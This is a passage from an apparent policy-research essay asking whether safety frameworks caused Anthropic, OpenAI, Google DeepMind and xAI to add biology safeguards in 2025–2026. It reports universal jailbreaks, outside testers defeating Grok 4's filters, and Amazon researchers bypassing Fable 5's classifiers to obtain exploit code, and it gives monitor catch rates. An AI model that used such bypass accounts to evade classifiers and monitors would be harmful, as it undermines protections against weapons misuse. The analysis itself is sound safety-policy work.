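Their alternative is the NESS test, which Wright (1985) developed in *Causation in Tort Law* from the work of the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher John Mackie. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The first fire, a house, oxygen, dry ground and the absence of a fire brigade are together enough to destroy the house. Without the fire they are not, so the fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason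 if the two merge, but not if it arrives late, because its set must include a house that is still standing.

If a developer's framework requires a classifier and its largest customer won't sign a contract without the same one, the NESS test counts both the framework and the customer's demand as causes, even though either alone would have led the developer to add it. If the framework leads the developer to add a classifier in March, and the government would have ordered one in April, only the framework is a cause.

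Some defenders of the but-for test describe the outcome in more detail. They argue that without both fires, the house would not have burned at that minute or left that pattern of debris. Wright and Puppe object that with enough detail anything becomes a cause. The same objection could apply to asking when a safeguard would have arrived and how strong it would have been. We can answer it by including only details that matter for their own sake, and choosing them before looking at the causes. For example, a three-month delay in adding a classifier should be included because it gives people more time to misuse the model, while the colour of the warning message can be left out because it doesn't affect anyone's safety.

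Sometimes no cause is enough by itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many UK businesses had insurance that covered only disease within a set distance, typically 25 miles, so the country's highest court had to decide whether local cases had caused national restrictions. The government had reacted to all the cases in the country, and would have done the same without the few near any one business. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the court rejected the insurers' but-for argument and held that every case up to the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of it. A developer that adds a safeguard under pressure from many customers, employees and officials may be in a similar position.

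The NESS test has its own difficulties. *Causation and the Law*, an article on Wright's version, finds ambiguities in what he means by "necessary" and "sufficient". Wright and Puppe's example shows why the meaning matters. A woman drinks a deadly poison and is beheaded before it works, so the poison did not cause her death, even though it would certainly have killed her. The laws of nature determine what is sufficient in cases of fire and poison, but no such law determines when a policy and a worried board are together enough to make a company add a classifier. A researcher has to judge that from the same incomplete record.

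### Which question matters for keeping a rule?

The NESS test suits someone who wants to assign credit or blame for a past decision. Even courts consider damages separately. Under what Wright and Puppe call the "no worse off" limitation, a defendant who caused an injury may owe nothing if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody was responsible.

A policymaker deciding whether to keep a rule needs to know how future releases would differ without it. This question about the effects of causes is easier to answer. In the table of 100 releases, the rule produces a net gain of 30 safeguards in both columns, so a randomised trial would give the policymaker an exact figure even though the probability of causation could only be narrowed to between 0.375 and 0.625. Someone thinking of extending the rule to new developers needs to know the chance that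 it would produce a safeguard where there is none now. If the rule never stops a developer from adopting a safeguard, Tian and Pearl's formula for this chance is (a − b)/(1 − b), or 0.6 here.

Repealing a rule is different from never having had it. Companies may keep the classifiers they have built, so a rule that made a large difference when it was new may make little difference now. Testing two overlapping rules separately can lead to the opposite mistake of underestimating what repeal would change, because neither rule appears to make a difference and both are then repealed. A whole body of requirements can make a large difference compared with having none (the regime effect), even if no single requirement makes a difference on its own.

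A redundant rule can also be worth keeping as insurance. Suppose a law and a company's own framework both require a classifier, and without the law there is a 20% chance that the company will weaken its framework next year and switch the classifier off. Repealing the law would have no immediate effect, but it would lower the chance that the classifier is still running a year later from nearly 100% to about 80%.

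## Did Anthropic's own policy cause the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. For such cases, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model didn't need even stronger ones. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or make such a weapon and use it. Anthropic measures that help against what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given money and up to a year.

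The policy also gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. They decide after the staff who test a model write a report and a second internal team criticises it. They chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 but kept ASL-2 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day.

Anthropic made the main decision about the safeguards before it had the test results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the decision came after the launch of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model was below the threshold, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected its successors to come near the threshold soon. The company therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not established that the model needed it. It wanted to be ready before the protections became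 mandatory and to start refining them early. In October 2024, seven months before Opus 4 launched, Anthropic had already published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included real-time classifiers and a second person's approval for access to model weights.

If the policy caused the stronger safeguards, it did so mostly before the tests of Opus 4. Staff knew which safeguards a future model would trigger and built them in advance. The tests supported a choice the company had already made, so tracing only the steps from the tests to the release would miss most of any influence the policy had.

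Anthropic's descriptions of the choice don't quite agree. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which suggests the safeguards were voluntary. But it also reported that it could not rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4, and under the policy that alone made the safeguards compulsory. The text of the policy therefore favours the view that Anthropic had to apply them.

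### What Anthropic added

The main protection against misuse was a set of real-time classifiers. Anthropic sorted uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable categories, and trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The safeguards targeted universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. Anthropic worried less about someone extracting a single fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, because building a weapon takes a long series of difficult steps. Slower monitoring systems look for attacks that the classifiers miss, and Anthropic aims to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering one. It also pays outsiders who find universal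 jailbreaks, through a bug bounty that began before the launch, with the new classifiers guarding Sonnet 3.7. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls, including limits on outbound data. Employees who need access to model weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software.

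Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives some idea of the classifiers' effect. On tens of thousands of plainly prohibited requests, on topics from hate speech to cyber attacks, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. The overall gain was small because few of the failures concerned biology. When Anthropic ran the biology requests again, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer.

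### What the biology tests found

Most of the tests were designed to rule out a danger. A low score shows that a model is too weak to worry about, but a high score doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. Tests that could establish a danger are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

In the most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated "uplift" by dividing each Claude group's average by the control group's. Every participant made at least one critical error.

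| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uplift in planning a weapon | 2.8× or less acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 0.50 rules the danger out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |

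Opus 4's uplift was below the level that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered the result too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible, because the trial was too small to be precise. Anthropic reports margins of 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be anywhere from about 1.3× to 6.3×. The upper line was also too high for this trial to reach, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×.

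The same caution could have led Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards to Sonnet 4. The margin of error on its trial result runs from about 0.8× to 4.4×, and the trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's method called for further evaluation. Anthropic cleared the model partly on the judgment of Deloitte's specialists, who found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Critics doubted that anyone could confidently rule out the danger from Sonnet 4 on such evidence.

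Other tests showed little difference between the models. Even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images. The clearest warnings about Opus 4 came from its score of 0.83 on the first virology task, which exceeded the threshold for ruling the danger in, and from the testers' reports. Deloitte's staff saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, and several outside testers said the model's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

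Anthropic interpreted mixed results strictly for one model and leniently for the other, and neither decision followed from a score alone. The policy's default for doubtful cases therefore applied only after people had judged how much doubt there was.

### Did the policy make the difference?

The different treatment of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is the best evidence that Anthropic's policy caused the stronger safeguards. Anthropic released both models on the same day but applied the new classifiers only to Opus 4. A company acting on fear alone might have given Sonnet 4 a lighter version of the classifiers, since that model had also improved at biology. The contrast is weaker evidence about the security measures, because controls on employees' laptops protect every model the company owns.

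This comparison is only moderate evidence that Anthropic added the safeguards because of its policy rather than because it feared the harm. Anthropic had decided in advance to protect its next top model, and Opus 4 was the more advanced of the two regardless of the test results. A company without a policy might also have tried a new and imperfect classifier on a single model first.

Anthropic published tables that match its safeguards to each criterion of the two ASL-3 standards, such as layered defences, fast repair of weaknesses and rules for trusted users, but many other sets of measures could also have met those criteria. Since October 2024 the standards have mostly set goals and left the methods open. They don't specifically require real-time classifiers or limits on outbound data. The classifiers' restriction to biology suggests that Anthropic's view of the danger shaped them more than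 the policy's wording did.

Anthropic's security staffing is harder to explain without the policy. The company expected the security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security, and at launch it reported 5.2%. Anthropic may have hired until it met its own minimum, but it may also have based the range on existing staffing plans, so the figure is suggestive but not conclusive.

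Anthropic credits its policy with the stronger safeguards. In a report on the deployment safeguards, it wrote that it implemented them "in order to meet the standard". In its February 2026 review, it said the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave the classifiers as its example. It called this an "internal forcing function" because making safeguards a condition of launching a model showed a growing workforce that they mattered and pushed teams to finish them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes the same mechanism as the policies' first goal.

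The 2026 review deserves some weight because Anthropic also admits failures in it. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it conceded that its uncertainty about the thresholds made the case for action weak. However, Anthropic had promoted its policy for more than two years, so it had a strong incentive to say the policy worked. Both statements also come from Anthropic, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

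These accounts don't mention anyone who wanted to launch without the classifiers and gave way because of the policy. Internal criticism certainly existed, since the process requires a team to write it, and that team's comments might be better evidence than all the statements above if Anthropic ever published them. The cost of the classifiers is also weak evidence that the policy made the difference. They sometimes block legitimate questions and use extra computing power, but Anthropic described the added computation as moderate and later said it had carried out ASL-3 at reasonable cost. A company could plausibly have spent that much without a rule.

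Fear of the harm is also well documented. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, thought the newest models might help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. That belief is a reason to install a classifier whatever a policy requires.

### The policy changed before the launch

On May 14, 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to protect against. The amended footnote excluded all "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 still had to protect against employees without such access.

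Critics argued that the definition might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that Anthropic had not said how large a share. Criminal hackers often take over an employee's account, so a company that doesn't protect against well-placed employees may struggle to stop hackers as well. The timing also made critics suspect that Anthropic had lowered the standard because its controls did not meet the old one.

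Anthropic called the change minor and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and the company thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so it thought they added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a stolen model could also spread and give many people an unprotected copy.

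It is unclear whether Anthropic ever broke the older version of the policy. The policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, and the company may have used some. The policy could also be formally amended, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposing a change and the board approving it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

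Anthropic evidently took the wording of its policy seriously, because otherwise it would have had no need to amend a footnote the week before the launch. But when the wording came close to conflicting with the release plan, Anthropic changed the wording. The policy seems to have held the company to a standard that the company could still adjust, so it deserves credit only for the standard that remained after the amendment.

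A dispute over ASL-4, the next level up, raises a similar problem. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that Anthropic had promised in its original 2023 policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic dropped the promise on March 31, 2025, about seven weeks before it launched Claude Opus 4. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and rejected the idea that the company could change its commitments at any time.

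After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is correct. One threshold concerns substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against it before release. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also required "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model. The May 2025 policy contains no such tests and leaves the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update. In the changelog, Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in distinct levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Lovely added to his article that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy.

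The critics are right that Anthropic removed a written condition before it would have applied. That condition concerned preparations for later, more dangerous models. Keeping it might have delayed Opus 4 while staff wrote the missing tests, but it would not have strengthened the model's safeguards. The insider footnote matters more here because it changed what those safeguards had to achieve.

### What else could Anthropic have been complying with?

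No frontier AI safety law bound Anthropic in the United States in May 2025. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties for general-purpose models all came later. Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and joined a set of international commitments in 2024, and it said its policy helped satisfy both. It also said the policy followed the spirit of government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States.

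The case can therefore show at most the effect of a company's own rule or of laws it expected, not the effect of a law in force. The effects of the rule and the expected laws are also hard to separate, because Anthropic wrote the rule partly with such laws in mind.

### Would the safeguards have come anyway?

Anthropic would probably have adopted some kind of biology classifier eventually. Its leaders feared biological weapons, the cost was moderate, and even ASL-2 already required automated detection of misuse. The main reason for doubt is the company's claim that it developed its classifier methods to comply with the policy. If that is true, Anthropic without the policy might have reached 2025 with the same fears but no classifier ready to deploy.

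The policy most likely affected the timing of the safeguards more than anything else. Anthropic had them running on launch day, while it was still studying whether Opus 4 needed them. Without a rule for doubtful cases, it could easily have released the model under ASL-2 and waited for the results. Anthropic said it wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory, and in early 2025 its own policy was what would make them mandatory. It also wanted an early start on refining the system. That reason would have applied without any policy, so some of the head start might have happened anyway. The evidence isn't enough to estimate the policy's effect in months.

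The policy probably did more to strengthen the security controls than the classifiers. A company worried about biological weapons had good reason to make its classifiers work well with or without a policy. Anthropic's own defence of the footnote implies that this worry gave it less reason to spend heavily on preventing theft. Because the policy required both protections for a model at CBRN-3, it probably brought more security than fear of bioweapons alone would have. But every AI company wants to keep its weights from competitors, and many of the planned controls were already in place in October 2024. The footnote then reduced what the policy demanded. Those demands don't explain everything Anthropic did, since its rule that a second person must approve access to the weights constrains the same insiders whom the new footnote excluded.

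The claim that the policy made the safeguards last has the least evidence. At launch, Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if further tests cleared Opus 4. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows that in August 2026 the company was still running biology classifiers on a newer model, though it had retrained them to block fewer harmless requests. By then it had rewritten the policy, dropping an earlier commitment to pause, and had revised the new text four times, most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic may have kept the classifiers because the newer models were more capable, because new laws had come into force, or because it had already built them.

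## Why did OpenAI and other developers add biology safeguards in 2025?

On July 17, 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first of its products that it treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent can browse websites, run code and read a user's files and email while it works through a long task. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and called the decision precautionary.

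When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on April 16, its Safety Advisory Group placed the model below High, but the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. On June 18, 29 days before ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) forecast that upcoming models would reach High and described the safeguards the company was preparing.

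### What the label triggered

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Because this training sometimes fails, two other models check its conversations. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which judges whether the user can safely see it. The checks cover users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for people who repeatedly try to get this help. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

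OpenAI published test results for most of these layers. Without the other layers, the trained model responded safely 87.9% of the time to difficult prompts from biologists trying to get unsafe answers. o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3 and also rated below High, did so 77.9% of the time. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them.

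### What the biology tests found

Most of the capability tests used versions of the model without its usual refusals.

| Test | Design | ChatGPT agent | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers about weapons | Questions on five stages, from idea to release | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions with images | No better than earlier models | Average human 40%, which even the older GPT-4o beat |
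| Laboratory protocols | 108 open questions about failed experiments | Best of the models, but below the experts | Median of 19 PhD scientists 42% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Multiple choice, on things rarely written down | Between 63% and 80% | 63% beats four in five PhD experts; the experts' consensus scores 80% |
| World-Class Biology | Ten questions that need an exhaustive literature search | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

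SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the World-Class Biology test. Eight of its staff tried the agent and rated it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that involve finding and combining many sources, where they saw some qualitatively new abilities that would be useful to an attacker. The numbers are small, and if every question were equally hard, a model with o3's success rate would still get four or more right on the test about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually failed, which favours any model that fails on different ones.

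OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with an unguarded version. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average and thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. But they also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

In a separate trial, people with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took quizzes on making two biological agents, once with ordinary internet resources and once with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. These results are fairly good evidence against a large benefit, but a small one remains possible. OpenAI ran the trial to test its safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

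### Why was o3 below High and ChatGPT agent above it?

On most tests, then, ChatGPT agent scored about the same as o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier without the label. On laboratory protocols, o3 had at first looked slightly better. In April, OpenAI reported that o3, with browsing and without safeguards, scored just above the median expert. It lowered that score in July after removing more questions whose answers had leaked onto the web.

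New abilities from the agent's tools could explain the difference. If so, the improvement should be concentrated in tasks that need search, as SecureBio found. The seven experts' ratings fit this explanation less well, because the experts found the agent weaker at carrying out tasks than at answering questions. o3 could also already browse. On August 7, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the High label to the reasoning version of GPT-5, a general-purpose chatbot, so the label can't have depended on the agent's tools.

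Another possibility is that OpenAI had become more cautious. That would explain why similar scores led to a stricter label in July than in April, and why OpenAI justified the label more by the overall trend than by any single result. OpenAI argued that each recent gain looked minor, but that several together could take a model over the threshold. Its framework allows this reasoning because it calls for "holistic judgment" and no score alone decides the label. Anthropic had also set a precedent in May by applying ASL-3 before deciding whether Opus 4 needed it.

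OpenAI may also have waited to use the label until its safeguards were ready. If so, early versions of the safeguards should have been running before July, and there should have been no period in which OpenAI considered a finished model High but lacked the means to protect it. Early versions were running before July. OpenAI installed a monitor that could block biology answers before it released o3, and in a simulation the monitor missed only 4 of 309 dangerous conversations. In its June post, OpenAI described o3 as one of several models already running initial versions of the full plan, which helped staff fix problems. The UK institute's first attacks were also on o3. A High label in April would have forced OpenAI to hold o3 back until the Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards, whereas by July the label was much less of an obstacle to releasing models.

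Greater caution is the best explanation for the High label, and having finished safeguards probably made it easier to be cautious. The Safety Advisory Group's records could be used to test this. If the group judged the agent High weeks before the safeguards passed their tests, and the launch waited, then the framework delayed the launch. If the judgment and the passed tests came at the same time, the label may have depended on the safeguards being ready, which reverses the order in the framework.

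### How much of this did OpenAI's framework cause?

OpenAI added a biology monitor to o3 although the model was below the threshold, so it would probably have added one to ChatGPT agent without the label. This is evidence against a large effect. The framework was still partly responsible for the preparation, because it calls for staff to start work on safeguards once a system seems likely to cross a threshold, but it did not require OpenAI to use them on o3.

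The High label probably mattered more for how thorough the protection was. For a model with that label, the framework requires a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm and show how well each protection works. The Safety Advisory Group must then find the remaining risk low enough. OpenAI didn't have to do this for o3. It also tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards much more widely than o3's and opened a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, though it might have done some of this for any product that could act on the web.

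Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave a reason for the safeguards that did not depend on a framework. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) quoted him as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. OpenAI's caution also brought it praise. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* (Teran), written for the security nonprofit NTI, commended the company for choosing the High label without definitive evidence.

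### The open-weight model

During the same weeks, OpenAI postponed a different model, whose weights it planned to publish so that anyone could download, run and modify it. Users can remove such a model's refusals and run it without the developer's classifiers, so most of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent would have been useless on this model.

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice. In June, chief executive Sam Altman attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On July 11, the week before the planned launch, he announced another delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quoted his explanation that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight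 model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, made the same point and added that the standards for an open release were high.

OpenAI released the model on August 5 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, about three weeks later than planned. Before the release, its researchers simulated an attack by retraining the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this retrained version stayed below the High capability threshold.

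The test closely matches OpenAI's framework. The April version, published three months before the delay, counts releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and gives retraining as an example of how to test a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. This is moderate evidence that the framework shaped the testing, but weaker evidence that it caused the delay. Altman and Clark spoke of irreversibility, which would worry a careful company even without a framework, and OpenAI had already postponed the release in June for reasons unrelated to safety.

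### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", which work like OpenAI's thresholds, and a lower alert threshold that warns staff when a model is getting close to one. The critical level for weapons of mass destruction applies to a model that can substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold. The company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, and it added safeguards in the meantime.

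The model scored higher on multiple-choice tests than any earlier Gemini model the company compared it with, but the decision depended mainly on expert judgment. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios, then estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They judged that it would help substantially more than web searches at some stages. In a separate assessment, specialists found that some answers were precise enough to use, but that the model didn't consistently get an attacker through all the hardest steps.

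Google DeepMind launched the model with measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring of usage and penalties for abusive accounts. Staff also wrote a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards were adequate, and an internal council reviewed it before launch, as the framework requires. The review is fairly specific evidence of the framework's influence, since a company that was merely worried could have installed filters without such a review. The safeguards themselves are harder to assess. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of four developers, found almost no information in Google DeepMind's report about how the safeguards worked or how effective they were.

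### xAI's filters came after the launch

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did things in a different order. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), a draft of its risk management framework, stated an intention to build in "adequate safeguards prior to releasing it for general availability", where "it" was the company's model, Grok. The draft left the choice of thresholds for later.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
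| --- | --- |
| February 20 | xAI publishes the draft framework |
| July 9 | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| July 10–11 | An outside tester finds almost no protection against dangerous requests |
| July 15 | The tester notices simple keyword filters for chemistry, biology and self-harm |
| July 17 | Fortune reports that xAI has published no system card |
| August 20 | xAI publishes its framework and a model card for Grok 4 |

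The post *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) reports the July test results and adds that the new filters stopped none of the methods it describes. The press criticism appeared in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI's documents don't give a date for the filters, so the July 15 date comes from a single outside observer.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) attributes the filters to the model's strong abilities in biology. Grok 4 scored 60–71% on the text questions from a virology test on which experts average 22.1%, and 44–47% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, where experts average 38.4%. Those abilities did not appear between July 9 and July 15, however. If they were the whole reason, the filters should have been ready at launch. Public criticism fits the dates better, although xAI may have been working on the filters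 already and simply released the model first.

The final framework can't have caused the July filters unless staff were already following an unpublished version, but it may have shaped what replaced them. xAI (2025) lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon for which its filters should block detailed help, and allows a model's release only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The protection was still unreliable. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by a critic who tracks developers' safety practices, reported that Grok 4 still answered a direct request about a chemical weapon after the card came out, and stopped only later.

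The February draft seems to have had little effect on the launch. It didn't require anyone to act, and AI Lab Watch says it was never implemented.

### What does the similar timing show?

Four developers added or strengthened biology safeguards within about three months.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Developer's finding on biology | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22 | Could not rule out the threshold | Running at launch |
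| Grok 4 | July 9 | Above experts on two tests | Simple filters six days later |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17 | High, without definitive evidence | Running at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1 | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided | Running at launch |

The safety frameworks differ in their thresholds and procedures, and at least four other causes would also have produced similar timing. The timing therefore does not establish that the frameworks had started to work across the industry.

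Leading developers' models were improving together. An early version of xAI's model card summarised tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Grok 4 without safeguards, much like other leading models, might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. xAI removed the passage a day or two after publication, according to AI Lab Watch. If all the leading models became dangerous at about the same time, worried companies would have reacted then, with or without frameworks.

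The companies also copied one another. OpenAI noted in its April framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. After Anthropic launched a model with stronger protections, competitors could see that customers would accept them.

The four companies also relied on some of the same advisers. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, helped xAI choose which steps to block, and developed the virology questions that all four used in some version. Their similar findings are therefore weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

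Finally, all four could anticipate regulation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, traces many of the frameworks to a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish a framework. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply the day after Google DeepMind published its model card. xAI mentioned in its model card that Grok 4 was available in the EU.

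Suppose the probability of safeguards appearing this close together is 0.6 if each company's framework was responsible and 0.5 if these shared causes were. These figures are invented, but any plausible pair would be similarly close. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so someone who started at even odds would raise their belief that the frameworks were responsible from 0.50 to only about 0.55.

The three companies with working frameworks launched models with safeguards in place, while xAI, which had only a draft framework, added weak safeguards after launch. This suggests that frameworks affect when safeguards arrive and how good they are more than whether they arrive at all. But xAI also had only a few safety staff, according to AI Lab Watch, and comparing one company with three others can't separate the effect of the framework from the effect of staffing.

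OpenAI's response to Grok 4 gives a little more evidence that the company would keep its safeguards under competitive pressure. Its framework lets it reduce them if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI still applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which it released eight days after Grok 4 went on sale. This evidence is weak because eight days was hardly enough time to confirm how dangerous Grok 4 was.

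### From 2025 to the models of 2026

Developers kept the safeguards for later models. OpenAI was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it also treated as High in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind issued a third version of its framework in September 2025, and its *Frontier Safety Framework Report* on Gemini 3 Pro still lists weapons of mass destruction among the dangers it covers. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* reported that an input filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge.

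By then the laws had become a stronger rival explanation. xAI replaced its framework on December 31, 2025, the day before California's SB 53 came into force, and kept the commitment to heightened safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) cites the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. xAI first added its filter within a week of public criticism, but the filter now also helps the company meet legal duties, so the fact that xAI kept it into 2026 is poor evidence of why xAI added it in 2025.

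## What do the government interventions of June 2026 show?

In the 2025 cases, a developer's fear of biological weapons and its safety framework were both reasons to adopt the same safeguards, so it is hard to tell which one led to them. In June 2026, the US government wanted two models off the market and Anthropic wanted to keep them on it, so the cause of their withdrawal is much easier to identify. OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret.

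### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, much as it had done with an earlier Mythos model in April.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified weaknesses in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government heard about it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. Axios' *How Amazon and the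 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass |
| June 12, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to act |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
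| June 12, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all users |
| June 26 | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for a list of US institutions |
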